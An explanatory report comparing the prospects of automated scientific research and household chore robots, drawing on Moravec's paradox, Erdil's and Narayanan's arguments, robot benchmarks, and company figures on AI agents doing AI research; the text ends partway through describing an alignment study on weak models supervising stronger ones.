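# Will automated scientific research arrive before household robots?

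## What counts as automated research and as a household robot

Automated research is scientific work that AI systems do in place of people, such as reading papers, writing code, running experiments or proving theorems. A household robot is a machine that does physical chores in a home, such as washing clothes and cleaning up after meals. Engineers have pursued both for decades, and for most of that time people expected the household robot first.

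Dalvi (2025), in *Why AI Can't Do Your Laundry*, notes that most automation has replaced physical labour, from the textile machines of the Industrial Revolution to modern factories, and that only the latest wave of AI seems to have reversed the pattern. In 2022, OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, recalled then, in comments reported by The Decoder, that a decade earlier people had expected AI to affect physical work first, then cognitive work, and creative work "maybe someday". Now, he said, it seemed to be going in "the opposite order". The writer Joanna Maciejewska complained about this in a March 2024 post, which the web developer Hidde de Vries reproduces. "I want AI to do my laundry and dishes", she wrote, so that she could get on with art and writing. The same thing has happened in science. AI systems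 have advanced fast on research work since about 2024, while robots still often fail at laundry and dishes in ordinary homes.

Whether automated research arrives before household robots depends heavily on what the two terms mean, and people use both loosely. "Automated research" can mean anything from repairing a scientist's code to finding a new drug, and "household robot" can mean anything from a machine that folds a shirt for a company video to one that keeps a family's clothes clean.

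### The technology on each side

Most automated research now relies on language models. A language model is a neural network, a program that learns from examples. Developers train it on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can then answer questions, write code and work through an argument. Fortune (2025) uses the term "AI agent" for a system that performs tasks autonomously on a user's behalf. A research agent typically does this by running programs, reading the output and deciding what to try next.

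The counterpart in robotics is the vision-language-action model, which Anthropic describes as mapping camera images and an instruction directly to the motions of a robot arm. Developers usually pretrain one on broad data, then fine-tune it on a smaller set for a particular task. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot capabilities for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) cite a test of this approach by the Toyota Research Institute. In 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, a fine-tuned pretrained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task. The hardest chores still need fine-tuning, though, which is a drawback for a robot meant to work in homes its developers have never visited.

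In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance. This supplies much of the training data. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes how a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and developers train a model on the result. Teleoperation can also make a robot look far more capable than it is, because a person in another room may be controlling it as it does the chore.

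### What washing machines left over

To do a load of laundry, a person gathers and sorts the dirty clothes, loads the machine, adds detergent and chooses a programme. The machine washes, rinses and spins the clothes. The person then moves them to a dryer or a line, collects them once they are dry, folds or hangs them, and puts them away.

Doing the dishes also involves several tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *ATUS 2018 Lexicon*, which classifies the activities Americans report in a time-use survey, lists kitchen clean-up tasks that include clearing the table, putting leftovers away, rinsing dishes, loading and emptying the dishwasher, washing pots and pans, and wiping the table.

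Appliances long ago took over the middle step of doing laundry and dishes, the washing itself, by changing how it was done. The first washing machines imitated a person rubbing clothes on a washboard. According to EBSCO's *Electric Washing Machine Is Introduced*, they could not wash several items at once and wore out the fabric. Josephine Cochran's dishwasher of 1886 used a different method from a person's. According to Explain that Stuff, a person at a sink moves the dishes about in still water, while Cochran's machine held them in baskets and moved jets of water over them, which needs no hands.

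Washing and ironing a load of laundry by hand probably took 8.5 hours, according to Econlife (2021). Electricity cut the washing time for a 38-pound load to 41 minutes and the ironing time from more than four hours to an hour and three quarters, for a total of under two and a half hours.

One could say that the household robot arrived a century ago, if household appliances count as robots. Hackaday's *Robotic Dishwashers And Dishwashing As A Service* retells a possibly apocryphal story about an engineering professor who asked a class to design a dishwashing robot. Every group proposed a design with cameras and articulated arms. The professor then pointed out that Sears already sold a dishwashing robot for $300.

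The students did miss something, but anyone who owns a dishwasher still has work to do. Dalvi describes this work as mainly moving clothes or dishes to the right places and pressing a few buttons. Roboticists call the moving part manipulation, which means grasping, shifting and changing objects with hands or grippers. In *Why household robot servants are a lot harder to build* (2022), Hereid, a robotics researcher at Ohio State University, gives the examples of carrying plates and putting dirty laundry in the washer, which involve fragile, soft and sometimes heavy things of irregular shape. Hereid expected many more special-purpose machines in the near future but thought general-purpose home robots were "still a long way off". The article predates most of the robot models now in use, so it is better evidence of what the problem is than of how long it will last.

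Inventors may still redesign more household chores. A dishwasher that accepted plates heaped in any position would remove the need to load it carefully. A machine can count as a household robot without legs or a face. Rivière and Denain also don't require a particular form, and they assess whichever machine does a task best.

### The steps of a research project

Research divides into steps in much the same way. Someone chooses a question, reads what others have found, designs a study or a line of proof, carries it out, analyses the results and writes them up. Other people then check the work. In practice, researchers repeat some of these steps many times, since after a failed experiment they have to revise the design and sometimes the question.

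Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a finer breakdown for one field, research on AI. (O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American jobs.) The paper groups more than sixty tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The "run" phase, for instance, includes watching a model's training for signs of trouble and keeping large computer clusters healthy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same six phases to sort the work that the company's researchers hand to agents.

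The scheme suits an AI company better than it suits science as a whole, because it has no separate phase for outside review. In most fields, scientists give a claim little weight until someone outside the team has examined it. The seven-step version is therefore safer for comparing fields.

Machines took over some of the intermediate steps in research early on, as they did in housework. Calculators largely replaced the rooms full of "human computers" who once did calculations by hand. A calculator doesn't count as an automated scientist because people still do the work before and after the calculation, and a dishwasher falls short of being a household robot for much the same reason.

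### Six levels

No common scale covers both research and housework, so this report uses its own. The six levels below, three for research and three for housework, are paired by how much work they leave for people.

| What people still do | Research | Household robots |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the task | Directed research: AI completes well-defined research tasks that people choose and check | Demonstrated chore: a robot finishes one household chore without human control, in a place that people prepared for it or used in its training |
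| Give no help along the way | Unassisted project: AI takes a research question to a result that experts in the field accept, with no human help on the way | Dependable chore robot: a robot does laundry and dishes in a home outside its training, unattended, and succeeds at least nine times in ten |
| Little of the work at all | Full research automation: AI does nearly all the work of a field's researchers, at least as well and as cheaply | Widespread chore robot: many ordinary households own or rent a dependable chore robot |

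Directed research is close to what OpenAI calls an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it had such a system by September 2026. People at the company still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

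OpenAI's next goal, an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, is harder to place. Altman called it "a legitimate AI researcher" in October 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. *Research acceleration* gives no test for this goal comparable to the one for the intern, and it describes a system working under human supervision. OpenAI could therefore announce success in 2028 without having reached either of the upper two levels.

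The closest published match for those levels is Epoch AI's rating of each research task, which runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5. At 4, the AI "leads", which means it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At 5, it is "autonomous" and does the whole task with little or no human involvement. An unassisted project needs roughly a 5 at every step from the question to the finished result. Full research automation needs that across nearly everything a field does, and at a competitive price. Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are quite subjective, and the one-point difference between "leads" and "autonomous" can represent a great deal of human judgement.

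On the household side the levels draw on the five categories into which Rivière and Denain sort robot tasks:

- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the required capabilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope.
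- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

A convincingly demonstrated chore belongs in about the third category, where the review puts laundry folding. The review puts kitchen cleaning one category lower. These ratings apply to tasks rather than robots, so the best folding robot and the best dish-loading robot may be different machines from different companies. The laundry task also covers only folding, not sorting, loading or putting away. A dependable chore robot has to do all of the laundry steps and the dishes as well.

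The nine-in-ten requirement comes from the same review, which estimates that a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability would open up a large consumer market even at about $20,000. The review supports this price by noting that a professional cleaner in the United States costs $175 a visit on average, so a household that pays for weekly visits would recover the cost in around two years. That calculation assumes the robot replaces the whole visit, including cleaning the bathroom, and doesn't explain why 90% reliability should be enough. The figure is a reasonable guess at what buyers would tolerate. At 90% reliability, a robot that handled the dishwasher every evening would botch the job about three times a month.

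The 90% here is the whole-task success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot finishes the entire chore, with no partial credit. Suppose a chore has ten steps, failures are independent, and the robot cannot recover from a mistake. Then 99% success at each step gives 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, for the whole chore. With 90% success at each step, the rate is only about 35%, so a robot can look competent throughout a video and still fail to finish most of its chores.

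The definition of a household robot sets no minimum speed. Rivière and Denain find that household robots are two to ten times slower than people, but argue that this matters little for most chores if the owner can leave the robot to work unattended.

### Comparing like with like

The top two rows of the table describe capability, meaning what a system can do when someone tries it. The bottom row describes use, meaning what people rely on. A product can go on sale well before it has the capability its buyers hope for. Neo, a humanoid robot from 1X, has exactly the price Rivière and Denain had in mind, but according to the headline of Merritt (2026), *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, "it still needs help". Orders for such a machine are evidence of demand, and perhaps of optimism, but they do not show that a dependable chore robot exists.

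Mixing the rows can produce either answer from the same machines. As of September 2026, comparing directed research, which OpenAI said it had achieved, with the widespread chore robot, which plainly did not exist, put research first. Comparing full research automation, which no field had reached, with the demonstrated chore, which robots had already managed by folding T-shirts, put robots first instead.

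Even the entries within a row don't match exactly, least of all in the middle row. An AI system can fail at a research question many times and still complete an unassisted project, because a correct proof stays correct and the failed attempts can be discarded. A system that settled one open problem in fifty might be extraordinary, provided that experts could pick out the one good answer with less effort than solving the problem themselves. But dishes need washing every evening, so a robot that loaded the dishwasher properly once in fifty attempts would be useless.

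## Moravec's paradox and its critics

People who expect machines to do research before they do housework often appeal to Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning tasks people find hard have often been easier for machines than the perception and movement people find easy. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to get a computer to play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but very hard, if not impossible, to make it see and move about as well as a one-year-old child.

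In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) traced the discovery to the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs could already do logic and calculus about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. The gap remained nearly twenty years later. Carnegie Mellon had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but roboticists could build only a complicated, unreliable machine to move the pieces.

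Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. People and their ancestors have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has organised large parts of the brain for them. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" in a passage that *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) quotes at length. People overlook their skill at moving about because nearly everyone has it. Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

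Moravec expected household robots to arrive before automated research. He predicted that general-purpose robots would appear between about 2000 and 2010, run separate programs for jobs such as cleaning bathrooms and cooking meals from fresh ingredients, and eventually become cheap enough for some households. Robots that could reason would follow in the 2030s, and machines that ran companies and did the research would come only after 2050. He did expect stand-alone reasoning programs to become superhuman by about 2030, but the programs he knew needed small amounts of clean information that people had prepared for them.

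The household robots didn't arrive by 2010, and a shortage of computing power doesn't explain why. Moravec thought a billion operations a second would be enough for the first generation, and ordinary computers passed that long ago. Much of the later debate is about what else the robots needed.

### Erdil's calculation

The age of a skill can't fully explain how hard it is to automate. Basic communication is very old, yet computers pass information to one another far faster than people do. Erdil (2024) gives this example in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for Epoch AI, and then rebuilds Moravec's argument from estimates of what the brain stores and computes.

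Erdil begins with the size of the human genome, which he puts at about 400 megabytes, a good deal of it shared with plants. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and storing the strength of each in a single byte would take 100 terabytes, some 250,000 times as much. The genome therefore can't list the brain's connections. It has room for the brain's general layout, its learning rules and some basic instincts. On this view, evolution produced the network and its training method, and the training happens within each person's lifetime.

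Next, he estimates how much computation that training takes. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and Erdil counts each firing as roughly one operation. A person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, which gives:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

AI developers have access to that much computation. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) says that the training of leading systems passed 10²⁴ operations around 2023. These systems also learn from far more data than any person sees. Erdil reasons that they would already be superhuman if their learning methods were as good as the brain's. Since they are not superhuman, he concludes that the brain must have better algorithms.

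But the brain doesn't have better algorithms for everything. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them, which no person can do. Erdil expects the brain's advantage to be greatest for skills that are old and that natural selection has strongly favoured. Seeing and handling objects meet both conditions. Communication meets only the first, because an animal gains little from being good at it when the rest of its species is bad at it. The reasoning used in research is too recent for natural selection to have acted on it much.

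The weakest step is the inference that because the genome is small, the brain must learn nearly everything for itself. Zador had considered the same mismatch five years earlier and concluded almost the opposite, that animals inherit much of their behaviour as compact rules for wiring the brain. A colt can walk within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt, which leaves very little time for learning.

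Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested this idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and a second, 322 times smaller, to generate the first one's connections. The regenerated network got 94% of new digits right before any further training, close to the 98% that ordinary training achieves. Recognising digits is a toy problem, and the human cortex would need compression of 100,000 to a million times, but a very small "genome" can evidently carry some skill.

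If evolution did store skills this way, Erdil's total leaves out evolution's contribution, and 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations is too low an estimate for an ability like grasping. That would weaken his claim that developers already have enough computing power. It would have little effect on his predicted order of automation, because the inherited skills would mostly be old ones, such as seeing and moving, which he already expects machines to master late.

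### The variance test

Erdil also proposes a way to guess how hard a task will be to automate by looking only at how well people do it. If natural selection has strongly favored a skill, almost everyone will be good at it and the best performers won't be far ahead of the rest. A wide gap between typical and best performers with the same amount of training therefore suggests that evolution has done little to improve the skill and that machines will match humans at it early.

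Erdil says that one person's research productivity in mathematics could easily be ten times another's for genetic reasons. He cites no measurement for this, but a large gap is plausible, and a tenfold gap would suggest early automation of mathematics.

Nobody in this debate offers a figure for folding a shirt, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a typical adult with some practice takes 15 seconds and the fastest folder takes 5. The gap is only threefold, which points to later automation. The nearest real comparison is in a comment on Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter estimates that an ordinary 30-year-old could walk a marathon in about nine hours, against a record of about two, a ratio of 4.5. The commenter adds that an ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as long to think still could not beat the best in the world.

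The test has problems even as a rough guide. The size of the gap depends on what one measures, and some tasks, such as folding shirts, have a ceiling on performance that proving theorems does not. Single-digit addition also has a ceiling, and adults differ little at it. The test would therefore predict late automation, but calculators have done it for decades.

Another commenter raised Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players, whose abilities almost nobody could match with any amount of training. The reply was that these sports, unlike walking and running, are recent. That may reconcile these examples with the theory, but it makes the test less useful, because interpreting the gap now requires knowing the skill's evolutionary history. Erdil says that the test doesn't always work well and treats it as one signal among many.

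The order he arrives at puts these kinds of work early:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- novels, music and digital art
- the parts of senior management that people can do remotely

He expects car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because their work requires dexterity. He doesn't put teachers or pharmacists in this group, since working in person isn't enough to qualify. He doesn't list laundry and dishes, but they clearly belong in the late group too.

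Erdil gives no dates or success rates, and his ordering covers only the abstract parts of research. In mathematics those parts are nearly the whole job, so the argument could extend to an unassisted project. In biology they include reading papers and designing experiments, but someone still has to do the bench work.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, extended the reasoning to the whole American labour market. He used language models to score more than 19,000 tasks from the O\*NET database on four factors: variation in human performance, available data, the brain's algorithmic advantage, and tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words). Management, STEM and science jobs scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs as the least. This matches Erdil's order, but a match was almost inevitable because the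 scoring criteria came from Erdil's theory. The index therefore shows what the theory implies but offers little evidence that it is true.

### Narayanan's objections

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejected the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology. He argues that nobody has ever tested it. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot one rating against the other. His examples fill the four corners of that chart as follows.

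| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing tic-tac-toe, judging how bright a picture is | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, spotting hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and computers, because programmers routinely solve thousands of them. They mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, where nobody is making progress. That leaves tasks like soccer, which is easier for people, and web search, which is easier for computers. Anyone who looks only at these will conclude that people and machines have opposite strengths. An earlier forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, made much the same argument and concluded that how hard a task is for people tells us very little about how hard it is for computers,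 in either direction.

Some partial tests support Narayanan's criticism of the paradox as a general law. If tasks that are hard for people were usually easy for AI, difficulty for people and difficulty for AI would be negatively correlated. *HUME* (2025) compared people with language models on 19 combinations of text task and language and found a positive correlation of 0.52. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which uses six cognitive tasks designed for children, also found a positive correlation, which tended to be stronger for better models.

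Tasks that are harder for people are mostly harder for machines too, but several of the exceptions involve perception, as Moravec would have expected. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, 76% of the tasks that were hard for people were also hard for the agents. Only 11% of the tasks that were easy for people were easy for the agents, which the paper attributes to the demands of perception and interaction. *CogToM* (2026) tested whether models understand what other people think and perceive. On some questions where human experts almost always agreed, average model accuracy fell to between 30% and 80%, and was lowest on perception tasks. Models in *LEVANTE-bench* did very badly at mental rotation. None of these tests required a robot to handle physical objects.

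The sampling objection defeats the general law but not the claim that research will be automated before chores. That claim compares two kinds of work chosen in advance, so how well machines play tic-tac-toe doesn't affect it. A comment under the forum post suggests how both findings could be true. Within one kind of task, what is harder for people may also be harder for machines, while machines are much further along with some kinds than with others. A shirt may be harder to fold than a towel for both people and machines, and a machine may still prove a difficult theorem before it can fold the towel.

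The objection does show that research won't necessarily be automated early just because people find it hard, since people also find it hard to predict stock prices. An argument for early automation needs to identify a more specific difference between research and chores.

Narayanan also argues that reasoning isn't easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, from the 1970s, which could work out how to stack blocks. Such programs do well in closed domains with complete rules, like chess, and fail outside them. Open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can learn without everything else an animal brain does. He considers replacing human experts in law or scientific research "still very much unsolved".

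This is a serious objection to full research automation, and to unassisted projects in fields where someone has to choose the question and make sense of messy results. It matters less for directed research, where people do those things. The idea that reasoning depends on the older skills is also weaker now, because AI has learned to reason without them. In 2019 Zador thought that language and reason might be fairly easy to achieve once a machine had the abilities of a mouse. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that language models solve open problems in mathematics, while AI still can't clear a dinner table and wash the dishes.

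Narayanan's last objection is that the evolutionary argument can't predict when machines will get much better at skills that evolved long ago. Vision is among the oldest and most heavily selected skills, and people used to cite computer vision as a prime example of the paradox. Then, around 2012 and 2013, neural networks running on graphics chips became dramatically better at recognising objects. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough.

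But recognising a wine glass is only part of picking it up. In the interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet*, Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that a small error in locating the glass can break it.

### Data and feedback as explanations

A shortage of data could produce the same pattern, with evolution playing a much smaller role. Language models learn from what people have written, and people don't write down how to move an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can really explain it. For this reason, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) attributes the paradox to sparse data. Its main evidence is that a model with broad robot training could learn a set of household tasks from a few hours of extra data each, while a model without that training completed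 none of them. Physical Intelligence develops robot models and has a commercial interest in this explanation, since a company can collect more data.

Zador and colleagues disagree, describing the physical gap as architectural and unlikely to close through scaling alone. A robot has to act continuously, on noisy information, with no chance to undo a mistake. A human fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, while most robots are rigid, and separate teams design their bodies and control systems. Zador and colleagues are arguing for their own research programme, so they aren't neutral either.

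The evidence on what robots lack is mixed. In *RoboWits* (2026), a benchmark of unusual manipulation problems, people teleoperating a simulated robot solved all 60 sampled tasks, so a better controller was enough to solve them, at least in simulation. *SOLVE* (2026) put language-model agents in charge of a robot and found that contact caused more trouble than perception. Two causes accounted for over three quarters of the failures, one of which was a grasp that slipped or missed the object. An AI model assigned the causes, so the proportions are approximate.

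Contact may be hard for any controller to predict. Goldberg's example is a pencil pushed across a table with one finger. The direction it turns depends on microscopic points of contact underneath it, which nobody can see. People avoid this problem by curling their fingers around the pencil so that it can't slip away. A robot could presumably learn such tricks from enough examples, though better fingers would help.

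Narayanan offers another explanation, the lack of verifiers. A verifier is a fast, reliable way to check whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a test suite. A chess program can play millions of games and learn from every result, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and immediately check which were good. Erdil also thinks a task is harder to automate when feedback is hard to get, so he and Narayanan agree more on this point than their conclusions suggest.

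Chores fall somewhere in the middle. It is easy to see whether a plate is in the rack, but every attempt takes time and someone has to put the plates back. At one minute per attempt, one robot running nonstop would need 694 days to make a million attempts, and a thousand robots would need about 17 hours. Simulation is faster still, but it only helps if the simulated plates slip the way real ones do.

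All three explanations favour mathematics over the dishes. They differ about the rest of research, and about what could bring household robots forward.

| Explanation | Research | Chores | What would change the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain has better algorithms for old skills | Abstract parts early in every field, bench work late | Late, because they need eyes and hands | New learning methods that match the brain's at perception and movement |
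| Physical skills lack data | Early where text, code and proofs are plentiful, later where know-how goes unrecorded | Late until developers have enough varied robot data, then possibly fast | Much larger robot datasets, or robots that learn from ordinary video |
| Some tasks lack verifiers | Early in mathematics and programming, late where a check takes months or experts disagree | Possibly ahead of the less checkable sciences, because the result is visible | Realistic simulators or large robot fleets for chores, faster checks for science |

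Erdil estimates the chance of finding algorithms as good as the brain's by 2030. He assumes that the search will take between about 10³⁰ operations, an upper bound on the computation AI developers had already used, and 10⁴⁵, a physical limit on the search evolution could have carried out. He treats each power of ten in between as equally likely. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those fifteen powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, but thinks the true figure is significantly higher than 10% because developers could make up for worse algorithms with more computing power. The calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that each power of ten is equally likely, for which there is little evidence. Finding such algorithms would also give machines the brain's abilities in general, so automated research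 and the control of household robots might arrive close together.

The progress of walking robots is a problem for the evolutionary explanation. Animals walked long before any had hands like ours, and natural selection has surely refined walking as much as any other skill. Yet Goldberg describes four-legged robots, one of which sells for about $2,000, that cross rubble and get up after falling down stairs. He expects fully automated kitchens, by contrast, to take a long time. Feedback may explain some of the difference, since a robot's sensors can detect a fall immediately. Walking also requires much less of a machine than handling a wet plate or a crumpled shirt, regardless of which skill evolved first.

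## AI systems doing AI research

Research on AI itself should be easy to automate under any of these explanations. People do nearly all of it on computers, they leave behind plenty of text and code, and a program can often check a result within hours. AI companies also have a strong motive to automate it, because they make money by selling better models. AI research is the most advanced case of research automation so far, but most of the figures on it come from the companies.

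### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI based its September 2026 claim to have an automated research intern on records of how its own staff use coding agents, which write and run programs. OpenAI says that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than the humans worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

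eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* treats 3.1 as a measure of how much work people hand over, with several agents each doing a bounded piece of a job that a person has defined. It is not the number of researchers each person's agents could replace. Running time also includes the hours agents spend on failed attempts.

The agents' success rate is a better guide. OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each task would take a person and judge whether the agent had completed it, leaving out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours. Agents also needed more steering as tasks became more complex, so people were probably correcting them often on the tasks of a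 few days that the intern is also meant to handle.

This is directed research, with a good deal of direction. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

Some of the more convincing evidence comes from routine troubleshooting. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on other improvements. Staff say agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, although OpenAI points out that it had much more computing power by then.

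### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype meant to measure how much of the whole research process the company's AI does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

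Claude "led" less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. This is the second-highest level of autonomy, and a person still supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work reached at least the next level down, "collaborates", where Claude does large pieces of a task under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached the top level, "autonomous".

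Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so Claude was rating its own contribution. The records it used may also leave out some of the help people gave, such as a better experiment that a colleague suggested in person rather than on Slack.

The jump from 1% to 26% also depends on where the line between the two levels falls. A team that goes from approving every step to approving only the finished result moves its work from "collaborates" to "leads", even if the work has hardly changed. That would be a real change in how people work, but it doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times better at research in six months.

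### Fixed goals and open choices

Claude's most striking results come from tasks that have a fixed goal and can be checked quickly. In one test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude repeatedly rewrites and times the code, and the new version must pass the same correctness checks as the old one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

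According to a footnote, the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code. On this one task, Claude went from roughly human performance to far beyond it in less than a year.

Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour that didn't work out. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whose next step was better, the model's or the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

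These were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so a win rate above 50% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is still some evidence of progress, but Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals.

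### Time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of tasks that a system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, not the AI system.

METR pays programmers to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, and times them. One task is to write custom code for graphics chips to speed up a Python program that tests trading strategies. This takes human programmers about eight hours, according to Understanding AI. METR then has AI systems attempt the tasks and fits a curve that shows how their chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

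METR also gives an 80% horizon, which comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon and is always much shorter, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

METR's curve is logistic, so the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles, and those two numbers are enough to work out the rest of the curve. The odds fall from 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) at 27 minutes to 1 to 1 (a 50% chance) at 289 minutes. That is about 3.4 doublings, so each doubling cuts the odds by about a third. An eight-hour task would then succeed about 43% of the time. At a 90% success rate, the standard for a dependable chore robot, the horizon would be about seven minutes. That last figure is rough because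 it extends a fitted curve well away from its middle, but it shows how much the reported horizon depends on the success rate chosen.

The 50% horizon has grown enormously.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 2 seconds | Understanding AI |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | about 4 minutes | Anthropic |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | early 2025 | about 1.5 hours | Anthropic |
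| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours | Understanding AI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | about 12 hours | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | Anthropic |

METR revised its tasks in January 2026, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. Its table from that month gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of only one hour. Revisions of that size don't change the overall trend. Anthropic says the horizon has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

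METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of shorter tasks and plenty of longer ones that the model often fails. The January revision raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, still very few. Once a model can do most of those, a handful of tasks and the assumed shape of the curve largely determine the result. Even for Opus 4.5, the upper end of the estimate was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to a lack of data. "At least 16 hours" is therefore a lower bound. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

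A system with a long time horizon also can't necessarily do research. METR favours software tasks because they have clear success criteria and agents can check their own work. A 16-hour task of this kind is a large piece of directed research, but a research project that takes a person just as long may have no clear criterion for success, or may turn out to address the wrong question.

### Whole research projects

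In April 2026 Anthropic published what it calls its first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. A team of agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The weaker model stands in for people, who may eventually have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

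The problem comes with a natural scale. At the bottom is the weak supervisor's own performance. At the top is the performance of the strong model when it trains on correct answers. The score is the share of that gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (result − bottom) ÷ (top − bottom)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model, trained on correct answers, gets 80%. A method that brought the strong model to 70% would score one half.

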